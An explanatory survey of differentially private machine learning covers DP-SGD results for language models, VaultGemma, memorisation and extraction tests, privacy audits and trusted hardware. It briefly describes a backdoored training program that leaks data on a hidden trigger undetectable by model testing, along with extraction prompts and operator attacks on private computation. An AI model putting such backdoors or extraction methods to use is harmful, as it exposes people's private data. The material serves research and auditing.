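Li and colleagues had already found something similar for text. They fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to write restaurant descriptions from tables of facts. The private dataset had a little over 40,000 examples, each treated as one privacy unit. They scored the output by BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a text matches the wording of human-written references. The fine-tuned model scored 61.5 at ε = 3, 63.2 at ε = 8 and 69.5 without privacy. The same network trained from scratch at ε = 8 scored 24.2.

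Li and colleagues also tested whether the number of parameters was the obstacle. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the network and trains a small add-on, here with about 150,000 parameters. The noise vector is then about 29 times shorter than when all 125 million parameters are trained. Yet LoRA scored 63.4 at ε = 8, almost the same as full fine-tuning. Larger versions of GPT-2 did better than smaller ones at the same ε, even though the settings had been tuned on the smallest.

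The total length of the noise is a poor guide to its effect. In any single direction, the noise has a standard deviation of σC, however many parameters there are. Near a minimum, noise with standard deviation s in every parameter raises the loss by about ½s² times the sum of the curvatures in all directions. If the loss curves sharply in only a few thousand directions, noise in the millions of others does little harm. This would fit the observation, which Tramèr and Boneh mention, that neural network gradients tend to lie in a low-dimensional subspace. The lower bound of Bassily and colleagues still holds, but it concerns the worst possible dataset.

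For classification, Li and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a network pretrained to fill in missing words. On a set of over 60,000 film review sentences labelled as positive or negative, it reached 93.0% accuracy at ε = 3 and 93.8% at ε = 8. On a set of nearly 400,000 sentence pairs, where it had to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, it reached 86.4% at ε = 3 and 87.0% at ε = 8.

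Engineers usually fine-tune language models with small batches and a low learning rate. These settings gave poor results under DP-SGD, but large batches with a high learning rate worked well. Making the private task resemble the pretraining also helped. Li and colleagues added "It is" and a blank after each film review and compared the probabilities of "awesome" and "terrible" in the blank, instead of attaching an untrained output layer. This raised accuracy on the reviews by three to five percentage points.

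Their δ of 1/(2n) was loose, and their guarantee did not cover the text others had used to pretrain GPT-2 and RoBERTa.

### Whether public data is really public

Florian Tramèr, a co-author of both the hand-made-features paper and the language-model paper, became one of the main critics of this approach. In *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining* (2022), Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini object to calling such models private when their pretraining data comes from the web. People post their contact details for one purpose without expecting a company to train a model on them, and other people upload information about them without asking. A model can memorise this material during pretraining, and private fine-tuning does not remove it. The privacy guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data, so the model could still reveal someone's address from the pretraining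 data.

Even standard research datasets have this problem. Tramèr and colleagues note that ImageNet contains pictures of children and nudity, and that the creators of Tiny Images, a set of 80 million web images, withdrew it.

Tramèr and colleagues also question the accuracy figures, because every class in CIFAR-10 also appears in ImageNet. A network pretrained on ImageNet has already learned to recognise cats and aeroplanes, so fine-tuning only has to adapt it to small images. Sensitive data may be much less similar to images on the web. They cite BASIC-L, a large image model that scored 59.6% on a medical image benchmark without fine-tuning, only slightly better than guessing.

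They also point out that the approach works best with models too large for a phone or a hospital computer, so people have to send their data to a company's servers for training or predictions. Differentially private training protects the fine-tuning data from people who use the model, but the company running the servers sees more data than before.

Defenders can reply that the formal guarantee for the fine-tuning data is still correct and useful. The hospitals' patients get the same ε whether or not the network first learned from web images. Private fine-tuning also needs a smaller amount of sensitive data than private training from scratch. Li and colleagues hoped that this would encourage companies to collect less, although they admitted that it might encourage them to collect more. The guarantee does not cover the people in the pretraining data, and Li and colleagues themselves recommend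 more carefully curated public text.

The critics accept that some public sources are better than others, including low-risk Wikipedia text and data shared with explicit consent. They left open whether such data can replace web-scale collections. *Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective* (2025) points to another option, pretraining on synthetic data. But a generator of synthetic images may itself have learned from scraped photographs, in which case the problem remains in the generator's training data. The objection about model size has weakened, since developers have released capable models small enough to run on personal devices. The most direct answer is to pretrain the whole model with DP-SGD, which Google did in 2025.

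### Adapting the clipping threshold

The best clipping threshold C can change during training as the gradients shrink, so several methods adjust it along the way.

In one early approach, from 2019, the coordinator adjusts the clipping threshold C to keep about half of the gradients shorter than C. Measuring that share privately uses some of the privacy budget. *AdaCliP* (Pichapati, Suresh and colleagues, 2019) adapts the clipping separately for each coordinate of the gradient, which reduces the total noise. *GeoClip* (Gilani, Tasnim and colleagues, 2025) goes further by fitting the clipping to the geometry of the gradients.

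*Automatic Clipping* (Bu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) removed the need to choose a clipping threshold, C, by scaling every gradient to about the same length. De and colleagues had reported a similar result, that once C is small enough to clip nearly every gradient, its exact value hardly matters, provided the coordinator adjusts the learning rate to match.

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SlaClip*, found a way to measure the gradient lengths without an extra privacy cost. A gradient shorter than C leaves some of its allowance unused, which they call slack. With C = 1, for example, a gradient of length 0.6 could carry additional entries with a length of up to 0.8, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. Each step works as follows:

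1. Clip every gradient to length C as usual.
2. Append a few extra entries to each gradient that encode its slack. Keep the extended vector no longer than C.
3. Add up the extended vectors and add the usual Gaussian noise to every entry.
4. Use the main entries to update the network. Read the extra entries as a noisy, coarse distribution of the gradient lengths, and use it to set C for the next step.

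The sensitivity is still C, so Zou and colleagues can use the same noise and report the same ε as for ordinary DP-SGD. Changing C in response to the noisy entries is post-processing. The extra entries show how many gradients were close to the threshold and how many were close to zero, but not how far the clipped gradients exceeded C, because every clipped gradient has zero slack. In their main comparison at matched privacy levels, SlaClip had the best or second-best accuracy in every setting, and it depended less on the initial choice of C.

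Adaptive thresholds do not remove the bias that clipping causes. Shulgin and Richtárik proved in *On the Convergence of DP-SGD with Adaptive Clipping* (2024) that a threshold based on a quantile of the gradient lengths has a similar bias to a fixed one, although a suitable schedule can reduce the bias. Tramèr and Boneh had tried an adaptive threshold for their models and seen no improvement.

Adaptive clipping thresholds can also worsen the accuracy loss for rare groups. As the network learns to fit the majority, most gradients become short and the threshold falls with them. Clipping then shortens the few long gradients from poorly fitted groups even more. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) demonstrates this effect and proposes a lower limit for the threshold. A company training on the hospitals' records would have good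 reason to set such a limit.

Compagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings*, found that the best learning rate for DP-SGD grows in proportion to ε, so a coordinator that strengthens the privacy guarantee has to retune the learning rate. For a variant that uses only the sign of each gradient entry, the best learning rate hardly depends on ε. Their experiments suggest the same for DP-Adam, a private version of the optimiser most often used for language models.

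### How large a private model should be

Developers of ordinary language models rely on scaling laws, which predict the loss from the size of the model and the amount of training. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, worked out such laws for DP-SGD. Their central quantity is the noise-batch ratio, the standard deviation of the noise in the average gradient. With C = 1 it is

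σ̄ = σ / B,

where B is the batch size. Two training runs with the same model, the same number of steps and the same σ̄ should reach about the same loss, even if one has a strict ε and much data and the other a loose ε and little data. This holds as long as the privacy noise outweighs the ordinary randomness of picking a batch, which it usually does.

McKenna and colleagues trained BERT language models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 values of σ̄, the noise σ divided by the batch size, and recorded the loss during training. They kept the batch size at 1,024 and changed σ̄ only through the noise. For any planned run, a privacy accountant computes the σ required for the chosen ε, batch size, number of steps and amount of data. The measurements then predict the loss at the resulting σ̄. This let them estimate the results of training with enormous batches without running them,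 though they caution that the method may understate the benefit of large batches.

A larger batch lowers σ̄, but only up to a point. While the batch is a tiny fraction of the data, σ hardly has to rise when B doubles, so σ̄ falls by almost half. For larger batches, the bound of Abadi and colleagues applies, in which ε grows in proportion to q√T/σ. Since q = B/N for a dataset of N records, keeping ε fixed means that σ must grow in proportion to B, and

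σ̄ ∝ √T / (εN).

The ratio no longer depends on the batch size, so only more data, a larger ε or fewer steps can reduce it further. McKenna and colleagues put the turning point at a batch size of roughly N√(ε/T), which is about 790,000 for 100 million records, ε = 1 and 16,000 steps.

Training takes about 6MBST operations, where M is the number of parameters and S the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in each training sequence. With a fixed amount of computation, a developer can therefore use a larger batch only by choosing a smaller model, shorter sequences or fewer steps. Under DP-SGD this is usually worthwhile. At 10²² operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion under ordinary scaling laws. The usual advice for ordinary training is 20 tokens per parameter, but for ε between 1 and 10, McKenna and colleagues recommend between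 1,000 and 100,000.

More computation eventually stops reducing the loss. With 100 million records and ε = 1, the loss levels off at about 10²⁰ operations and a model with 114 million parameters. Loosening ε also helps less than one might expect. Even at ε = 1,000, which offers no meaningful formal protection against membership inference, the training settings needed are closer to those for ε = 1 than to those for non-private training.

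Using the wrong settings wastes computation. With 10 million records, a run tuned by these laws matched the best of three plausible alternatives with a fifth of the computation. It needed over 100 times less computation than the settings that ordinary scaling laws suggest. Under these laws, a developer could train a billion-parameter model well at ε ≈ 10 with an estimated billion people's data and about 10²³ operations. The laws are based on one type of model and one sequence length, and they cover training from scratch, so they can't be used to determine how large a model the hospitals should fine-tune.

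### VaultGemma

Google used these laws to train VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, and released its weights in September 2025. Sinha and McKenna (2025) described it in the blog post *VaultGemma* as the largest open model yet trained from scratch with differential privacy. In January 2025, the largest differentially private models had only hundreds of millions of parameters.

The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model trained on the same 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles as Google's earlier model, Gemma 2. The team cut the text into sequences of 1,024 tokens and treated each sequence as one privacy unit. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

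| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Training steps | 100,000 |
| Expected batch size | 517,989 sequences |
| Noise multiplier σ | 0.614 |
| Hardware | 2,048 of Google's TPU v6e chips |

Each chip processed four sequences at a time and repeated this 64 times before each update. The noise-batch ratio was about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. Across the network's billion parameters, the noise in the average gradient therefore had a length of only about 4% of C. The run processed about 53 trillion tokens, or 53,000 per parameter, which is within the range that McKenna and colleagues recommend. The final loss was within 1% of the predicted loss.

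The short sequences left more computation for large batches, but they also made the privacy unit smaller. A long document spans several sequences, so its guarantee as a whole is weaker. The δ is also loose, because thirteen trillion tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences, which puts δ slightly above 1/n.

The guarantee also depends heavily on amplification by sampling. The run used each sequence about four times on average. Against someone who knew which four steps used a sequence, the guarantee would weaken to μ ≈ 3.3 in Gaussian differential privacy, which offers little privacy. Users of the model don't know the steps, but Google drew the batches and could have recorded them. In any case, Google was the coordinator and processed the raw text, so the training hid nothing from it. This may matter little for text already on the web, but the hospitals would also have to give their coordinator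 the raw clinical notes.

The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The last column shows the score that random guessing would achieve.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 | 25 |
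| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 | 25 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 | 50 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions on a text) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 | 50 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 | about 0 |

Sinha and McKenna conclude that private training now gives models about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. This is fair for most of the table, although VaultGemma is well behind GPT-2 on HellaSwag. The gap to Gemma 3 is largest on TriviaQA, which requires knowledge of specific facts. One would expect this because private training limits what a model can learn from any single passage. Privacy may not account for the whole gap, because VaultGemma used the older architecture and training recipe of Gemma 2.

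### Memorisation and repeated text

Google tested whether VaultGemma had memorised its training data. The team drew about a million samples from the training text, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and checked whether it produced the next 50. An identical continuation counted as exact memorisation, and one with up to 10% of the tokens changed counted as approximate memorisation. VaultGemma produced no matches of either kind, while every other Gemma model in the comparison produced some. With no matches in about a million samples, the true match rate for text drawn this way is very likely below about three in a million.

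But random samples consist mostly of text that occurs once, for which the guarantee is strongest. The guarantee is weaker for a passage that occurs in several sequences, because each copy counts as a separate privacy unit. Google's sampling could include a document up to seven times because the team gave more weight to better sources. A popular passage may also appear on many websites.

The rule for groups of records gives a passage that appears in seven sequences a guarantee of only ε = 14 and δ ≈ 0.0009, which offers practically no formal protection against membership inference. The guarantee still limits verbatim copying. If the model could not otherwise guess the passage, the probability that it reproduces the text is at most about 0.1%. At eleven copies, the δ in the formula exceeds 1, so the formula no longer limits anything. Sinha and McKenna say that VaultGemma will generally be able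 to provide a fact that appears in many sequences. They recommend protecting all of a person's data as one unit wherever the developer knows whose data it is.

Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, looked for memorisation where it was most likely. They used Google's method to test 14,460 passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text. Each passage was 100 tokens long and occurred at least five times in the Pile, and its first half had only one continuation there.

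| Model | Exact matches | Matches within 10% |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% |

VaultGemma completed about 1,100 of the passages word for word. With five attempts per passage instead of one, its rate rose to 9.8%. Its rates were around 30% lower than the similar-sized models' rates. Differential privacy probably explains part of this difference, but model size and training data may also contribute, because Gemma 2 2B is twice as large as VaultGemma, larger models memorise more, and Llama was trained on different data.

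Google has not published VaultGemma's training data, so Diwan and colleagues could not check whether, or how often, it contained these passages. In one of their examples, VaultGemma was given the first half of a SHA-1 hash, a string of characters that looks random, and produced the second half exactly. A model can sometimes complete a text correctly without having seen it, but that is unlikely to explain this result. The hash had almost certainly appeared in many training sequences. This does not contradict the guarantee or Google's test, because neither covers text that occurs so often.

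Diwan and colleagues also gave the model 200 short prompts, such as a request for the email address of someone with a common first name. Two answers contained details of real people that the researchers could confirm online. They could not check the training data, so they do not treat this as calibrated evidence of memorisation. If the details did come from the training data, a per-sequence guarantee would offer little protection to anyone whose contact details appear on dozens of web pages.

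## Testing whether the guarantee holds in practice (2021 to 2026)

The ε that a company reports for a private network comes from a proof about an algorithm, but the program that trained the network may differ from that algorithm, for instance by clipping gradients incorrectly or adding too little noise. Google's search for memorised text in VaultGemma might have revealed a gross failure, but it gave no number to compare with ε. A privacy audit produces such a number by attacking the training procedure and calculating the smallest ε consistent with the attack's success.

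### How an audit works

The auditor chooses a dataset and one additional example, the canary, which should be easy to recognise. An X-ray with a wrong label would do. The audit then has five steps:

1. Train many networks without the canary and many with it, using the same DP-SGD settings.
2. Attack each network and guess whether it saw the canary, for example by checking whether its loss on the canary is below some threshold.
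3. Count the false positives (guessing that the canary was there when it was not) and the false negatives.
4. Compute upper confidence limits for the two error rates, FP and FN.
5. Take the larger of ln((1 − δ − FN)/FP) and ln((1 − δ − FP)/FN). The true ε is at least this large.

The last step is to solve for ε in the inequality e^ε · FP + FN ≥ 1 − δ, which limits how low an attacker's false positive rate (FP) and false negative rate (FN) can be. The inequality also holds with FP and FN swapped.

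Suppose the company trains 1,000 networks without the canary and 1,000 with it, with δ = 10⁻⁵. The attacker reports a canary in 50 of the first group and 300 of the second. If these were the true rates, ε would be at least ln(0.30/0.05) ≈ 1.8, but the attacker may have been lucky. With 95% confidence, the false positive rate is at most 6.5% and the false negative rate at most 72.8%, which gives ε ≥ ln(0.272/0.065) ≈ 1.4. If the company had claimed ε = 1, its code or its proof would almost certainly contain a mistake. If it had claimed ε = 4, the audit would neither contradict nor confirm the claim.

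### Attackers of increasing power

In *Adversary Instantiation* (2021), Nasr and colleagues ran this kind of audit with six attackers, each stronger than the last. They repeated most experiments 1,000 times. With that many trials, the highest lower bound on ε they could have established was 5.6, even if the attacker succeeded every time. The table gives the results they reported as numbers. Purchase is a dataset of shopping records.

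| What the attacker can do | Setting | Proven ε | Measured ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query the finished model about a random real example | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 0.31 |
| Craft the canary and see every intermediate model | Purchase | 2 | 0.25 |
| Also change the canary during training | Purchase | 2 | 0.37 |
| Insert a gradient directly | Ordinary training data | 1 | 0.3 |
| Also choose the whole dataset | Worst-case dataset | 4 | 3.6 |

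The remaining attacker crafted the canary but saw only the finished model. A crafted canary worked better than a random example, and letting the attacker also see the intermediate models helped little.

The first row shows how much the number of trials matters. The attacker correctly flagged 1.7% of the networks trained with the example and wrongly flagged 0.2% of the others. The ratio of these rates alone would suggest ε ≈ 2.1, but the rates are based on so few cases that the confidence limits reduce the estimate to 0.31.

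To make the canary easier to detect, the strongest attacker labels each training image with whatever the untrained network already predicts, so that the ordinary gradients are close to zero. It also sets the learning rate to zero, so that the network never changes. Each update then consists almost entirely of noise and, at some steps, the canary's gradient. The privacy proof covers this case, even though nobody would train a network this way.

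The measured 3.6 is so close to the proven 4 that better accounting alone could hardly lower ε further. A smaller ε would require a proof that assumes a weaker attacker, such as one who sees only the finished model. In federated learning, though, some stronger attackers are realistic because participants see intermediate models and choose the updates they send.

### Audits with two runs, or one

Training a large network thousands of times takes far too much compute. In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) audited DP-SGD with only two training runs. Their attacker sees every noisy update and can insert a canary gradient, so a single run provides many observations. The very revealing outputs that determine ε at a small δ are rare, but because DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise, the researchers could infer the probability of these outputs from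 more common ones.

In the earlier example, error rates of at most 6.5% and 72.8% correspond to μ ≥ 0.90 in Gaussian differential privacy, which means ε ≥ 3.9 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The general formula gave only ε ≥ 1.4 from the same counts. The higher bound is valid only if the mechanism behaves like a Gaussian one.

With this method, Nasr and colleagues measured values close to the proven ε on ordinary datasets as well as specially constructed ones. They also found bugs in private training code that earlier audits had missed, and they encourage developers to include such audits in routine tests.

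Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, reduced the number of runs to one by planting many canaries at once. The auditor flips a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it, trains a single network, then guesses the outcome of each flip, with the option to skip any that are doubtful. If δ is negligible, the chance of a correct guess is at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1), the usual limit for an attacker with a 50% prior. An auditor who gets 95 of 100 guesses right can conclude with 95% confidence that ε is at least 2.2.

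On CIFAR-10, Steinke and colleagues measured ε ≥ 1.8 for a network with a proven ε of 4, using an attacker who saw every intermediate model. The canaries lowered the network's accuracy by less than 5%. The method also works when the auditor sees only the finished model. In principle, the hospitals could plant canaries among their own X-rays without telling the company which ones. The test might expose a company that had left out the noise altogether, but passing it would not prove that the company had added the noise.

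Part of the gap between 1.8 and 4 comes from the statistics. The limit on correct guesses is exact for randomised response, where every answer is equally informative. With Gaussian noise, some canaries are easy to guess correctly, but for many a guess is little better than chance. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) treats the coin flips as a message sent through a noisy channel, and finds that the original method cannot reach the true ε of the Gaussian mechanism.

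Researchers have since found several ways to use more of the information. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes a 2024 variant in which the auditor includes one canary from each of several sets and guesses which one was included. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025) uses the whole curve of error rates instead of a single ε, and reports tight bounds from one run. Instead of making yes-or-no guesses, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, add up how strongly the updates point towards the canaries and treat the sum as approximately Gaussian. This gives tighter bounds than guessing.

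### What a gap between the two numbers means

A measured ε above the proven one is strong evidence of an error. If the measured ε is lower, the network may be more private than the proof can show, or the attack may be weak, and the audit alone isn't enough to determine which.

Results since 2021 favour the second explanation. Early attackers who saw only the finished model measured a small fraction of the proven ε, and many people hoped that hiding the intermediate models gave much better privacy. But *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that work from 2024 and 2025 came close to the proven ε with access to the finished model alone, in one case using only a planted image. It also reports that audits now come within about 30% of the proven value across a broad range of attackers.

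Modi and colleagues then reduced the measured ε of DP-SGD to nearly zero without changing the proven ε and with negligible loss in accuracy. They added a filter that ranks the training examples by how unusual they are under the current private model and drops the most unusual ones. This removes the kind of canary that auditors plant, so the measured ε falls. The proven ε stays the same because an example's score depends on the other examples only through that model, which means two neighbouring datasets are still neighbours after filtering.

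They acknowledge that this may reveal a weakness in current audits, and they don't present the low figure as a guarantee against all attacks. A filter like this would also be a questionable choice for the hospitals. Modi and colleagues found only a mild effect on minority groups when the groups were large enough or the filter dropped few points, but the filter might remove cases of a rare form of pneumonia that are needed for diagnosis.

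### Shuffled batches

Auditors use attacks to look for errors, but one common error is visible in the code. Many programs shuffle the records and cut them into equal batches, yet most of these report an ε calculated for independent sampling. Ertan and van Dijk (2026) explain in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* that programs avoid independent sampling because it is slow when the data do not fit in memory and produces batches of varying size, which are awkward for standard software.

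In 2024, Lynn Chua and colleagues showed that shuffling can give a much weaker guarantee, because the batches have a fixed size and an attacker can use the other records to find the batch with Anna's. Suppose a model has one parameter, Anna's record has a gradient of +C, and every other record has a gradient of −C. In a batch of b records without Anna's, the gradients add up to −bC. In the batch with her record, they add up to −(b − 2)C, or −(b − 1)C if a blank record with a gradient of zero takes her place. Either way, the sum differs from those of the other batches, so the attacker can tell which batch to examine.

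With σ = 0.5, δ = 10⁻⁶ and one pass of 100,000 steps, this worst case has ε ≈ 11. ε would be the same if the attacker had known her batch from the start, so the random order provides practically no protection. With independent sampling, the same noise gives ε ≈ 0.5.

The obvious remedy is to sample records independently, as the proof assumes. Chua and colleagues later proposed balls-and-bins sampling, which is easier to implement and puts each record into one randomly chosen batch per pass, independently of the others. The placement of the other records then reveals nothing about where Anna's is, and ε in the example returns to about 0.5. The random allocation scheme that Feldman and Shenfeld study extends this idea to records that take part in several steps. A coordinator that has already trained with shuffled batches can't correct the mistake by naming a different sampling method in its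 accounting, and should report the larger ε.

### The size of the divisor

A less obvious mismatch arises when DP-SGD divides the noisy sum of gradients. Dividing by a fixed public number is post-processing and does not weaken the privacy guarantee. But the usual divisor, the expected batch size qn, depends on the number of records n. If Anna withdraws, n falls from 100,000 to 99,999, and the noise after division becomes very slightly larger.

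Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, argue that the standard privacy accountants omit this leak. They credit Lebeda and colleagues with noticing the problem earlier, though without formally analyzing it.

An example with a one-parameter model confirms the argument. Suppose there are either four or five records, all with a gradient of zero. Every record takes part in the step, and σ = 10. The sum is then just noise with a standard deviation of 10C, which becomes 2.5C after division by four and 2C after division by five. An attacker who guesses "five" whenever the result is within about 2.2C of zero will guess "five" 73% of the time when there are five records and 63% of the time when there are four, a difference of almost 11 percentage points. The accountant's bound for a step with σ = 10 is at most 4 points. With a fixed divisor, the two cases would be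 indistinguishable.

With 100,000 records and one parameter, the change in the noise would be far too small to detect. But DP-SGD adds separate noise to each of a network's d parameters, and an attacker can estimate the noise level from all of them together. In the worst case, where the attacker can subtract everything except the noise, the privacy loss per step is μ ≈ √(2d)/n in Gaussian differential privacy, where n is the number of records. For a million parameters and 100,000 records, that is 0.014 per step, or 1.4 after 10,000 steps. The accountant's total for such a run, with q = 0.01 and σ = 4, was only 0.25.

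The size of the leak depends on what the attacker sees and on the amount of data. An attacker who sees only the finished model gets one reading of the noise level instead of 10,000, so in this worst case the leak stays at about 0.014. With a model and dataset the size of VaultGemma's, the total leak would be about 0.001, even if the attacker saw every step.

Dividing by the actual batch size can leak in the same way, because Anna's record makes any batch that includes it larger by one. But batch sizes already vary at random, so a difference of one is harder to attribute to her.

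Wang and colleagues audited the code of four published methods, including the one by Tramèr and Boneh. For the three that use the Opacus library, the researchers ran a version of the library that matched the published description, which was not always the version that the method's own code used. They tested a single training step on datasets of four and five images, with σ = 10 and 10,000 trials. In all four cases the measured leakage exceeded the claimed guarantee.

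These audits show that the error is real, but only for tiny datasets and one training step. For larger datasets, Wang and colleagues rely on theory. Their analysis assumes that the attacker knows which records were in each batch, so a real attacker might learn less than the weak guarantee allows.

Their review of Opacus found three divisors. Versions 0.12 and 0.13 divide by the actual batch size, versions 0.14 and 0.15 divide by the expected size, and versions 1.0 to 1.5.4 divide by the expected size rounded down to a whole number. Rounding usually solves the problem, because adding one record rarely changes the rounded number. At q = 0.005, though, going from 140,199 to 140,200 records raises the divisor from 700 to 701, a relative change 200 times as large as without rounding. Differential privacy has to hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, including rare cases like this one.

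Two groups disagree about how much this matters. Cebere and colleagues audited the rounded version and measured ε ≈ 2.5 on small datasets, where Opacus reported about 1.2. They found the accounting tight on large datasets. Wang and colleagues reply that the guarantee can be much weaker than reported even for large datasets, if the network has many parameters and the rounded number changes.

The coordinator can fix this without a trade-off by choosing a divisor in advance, say 1,000, and keeping it whoever joins or leaves. Opacus also has a setting that leaves the sum undivided. Alternatively, the coordinator can treat the number of records as public and define neighbours by replacing a record with a blank, as Ertan and van Dijk do, so that both datasets have the same expected batch size. The usual ε may not apply when a company uses the standard definition of neighbours with a divisor based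 on the true number of records.

### A lower limit on the noise

Ertan and van Dijk asked a different question: how little noise can DP-SGD use and still give a meaningful guarantee, even if the software is correct? They consider one pass over shuffled data in M steps. Their attacker sees every noisy update, knows the batch sizes and the sum of everyone else's clipped gradients, and looks for a record whose gradient reaches the full length C. They prove that at least one of the following must hold:

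σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M), or κ ≥ (1/√8) · (1 − 1/√(4π ln M)).

κ measures how far the attacker is from random guessing, which gives false-positive and false-negative rates that add up to 1. For some attack, the sum is at most 1 − √2 · κ.

In the proof, the attacker subtracts the known gradients, which leaves M noisy readings, one of which may contain Anna's gradient, and looks only at the largest. With 1,000 steps, the largest of 1,000 readings of pure noise is seldom more than 3.7 standard deviations above zero. Anna's gradient shifts one reading by 1/σ standard deviations. If σ is below 0.27, the shift is greater than 3.7, so her reading exceeds that threshold at least half of the time. The attacker's two error rates then add up to at most 0.55. Independent sampling weakens the bound on κ by a factor of about 0.63, because Anna's record may not enter any batch during the pass.

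This rules out a strong worst-case guarantee at very low noise, however good the accountant, but not useful private training. VaultGemma (σ = 0.614), Google's keyboard models and the networks of Abadi and colleagues all used noise well above the limit for runs of their length. Exceeding the limit is far from enough to ensure a strong guarantee, though. On CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, noise exactly at the limit (σ ≈ 0.29) gives ε of at least 19.5 after one pass and 103.7 after ten.

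Ertan and van Dijk also report that noise at this level seriously reduces accuracy, though most of the loss they measured probably comes from their training settings. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of a residual network trained for ten passes with batches of 128 fell from 80.1% to 40.4%. They had tuned the optimiser without noise and kept the same settings for private training, which Li and colleagues had found to work badly. With batches of 512 and slightly more noise, their network reached 59.8%, and De and colleagues had done far better with even larger batches.

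The paper attributes the limitation to the assumed attacker rather than to DP-SGD itself. A proof that covered only the finished model, or only typical datasets, might allow less noise. But the audits of the finished model suggest that hiding the intermediate steps would help less than people once hoped.

### What NIST asks of a privacy claim

In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published SP 800-226, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*. NIST arranges the parts of a differential privacy claim as a pyramid, in which each level depends on those beneath it. The top level contains ε and the privacy unit. Lower levels cover things that can undermine them, such as incorrect algorithms and faulty software, and the base covers how an organisation collects and stores the data. NIST asks evaluators to examine every level, because a small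 ε means little if a lower level fails.

The guidelines therefore cover the coordinator as well as the model user. An organisation has to state its trust model, meaning who sees the raw data and whom the noise protects against. It still needs ordinary security and access controls for any data it holds. NIST also warns about errors that a proof does not reveal, such as rounding errors in computer arithmetic, and recommends established libraries over new code.

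To meet this standard, a company that told the hospitals its pneumonia classifier had "ε = 1" would also have to state δ and whether the guarantee covers each image or each patient, and show that its program draws batches and adds noise as the proof requires. It would also have to tell them that its own staff could read every X-ray.

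## Proving to outsiders what the coordinator computed (2024 to 2026)

Under central DP, Anna has to trust that the company added the noise and that nobody used her X-rays for anything else. Companies have a motive to add too little noise, since it makes their models less accurate, and they also make mistakes. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent audit of Apple's differential privacy software that found one component uploading data with the protection switched off.

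*Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) proves that outsiders can't confirm a differential privacy guarantee by auditing the finished model. The proof uses a training program that outputs the training data when someone activates a hidden trigger. Nobody who only tests the program's models can detect the trigger.

Outsiders therefore need evidence of what the coordinator computed. Google has built systems in which people encrypt their data before uploading it, so the coordinator can process the data without reading it. Other researchers have designed methods that let a company keep readable records and require it to prove only that it ran DP-SGD as claimed.

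### Trusted hardware and remote attestation

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated area of a server where a program can run without the server's operator reading its data or changing its code. The processor encrypts the area's memory, so its contents are unreadable to the operating system, the software that manages virtual machines, and the staff who control them. AMD and Intel make server processors with this feature.

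Isolation is not enough, because the company chooses the program. If it loads one that copies every X-ray to a competitor, the hardware protects that program just as well. Remote attestation lets outsiders find out which program is running before they send it anything:

1. When the protected area starts, the processor computes a hash of the software inside. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one character of the software changes.
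2. The program generates a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt data with the public key, but decrypting it takes the private key, which never leaves the protected area.
3. The processor signs a statement containing the hash and the public key. A certificate from the manufacturer shows that the signature comes from a genuine chip.
4. A hospital checks the signature, compiles the published source code itself and compares the hashes. If they match, it encrypts its X-rays with the public key and uploads them.

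If the company changed σ from 4 to 0.4 in the code, the hashes would no longer match. The comparison requires a reproducible build, in which the same source code always compiles to exactly the same file.

Attestation shows which program is running, but somebody still has to read the code and check that it clips every gradient and adds enough noise. The hospital also has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, assume that the manufacturer and the operator are independent and do not collude.

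### Confidential Federated Computations

Even a correct program can leak data, because the operator decides when to run it and on what. Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Federated Computations*, describe several attacks on a program that adds exactly the right noise. The operator could:

- run the program 100 times on the same data and average the results, which makes the noise 10 times smaller;
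- run it once with Anna's data and once without, if the noise is the same every time, and subtract one result from the other to get her exact contribution;
- submit many copies of Anna's data as if they came from different people;
- save the program's state before a run and restore it afterwards, so that the program has no record of the run.

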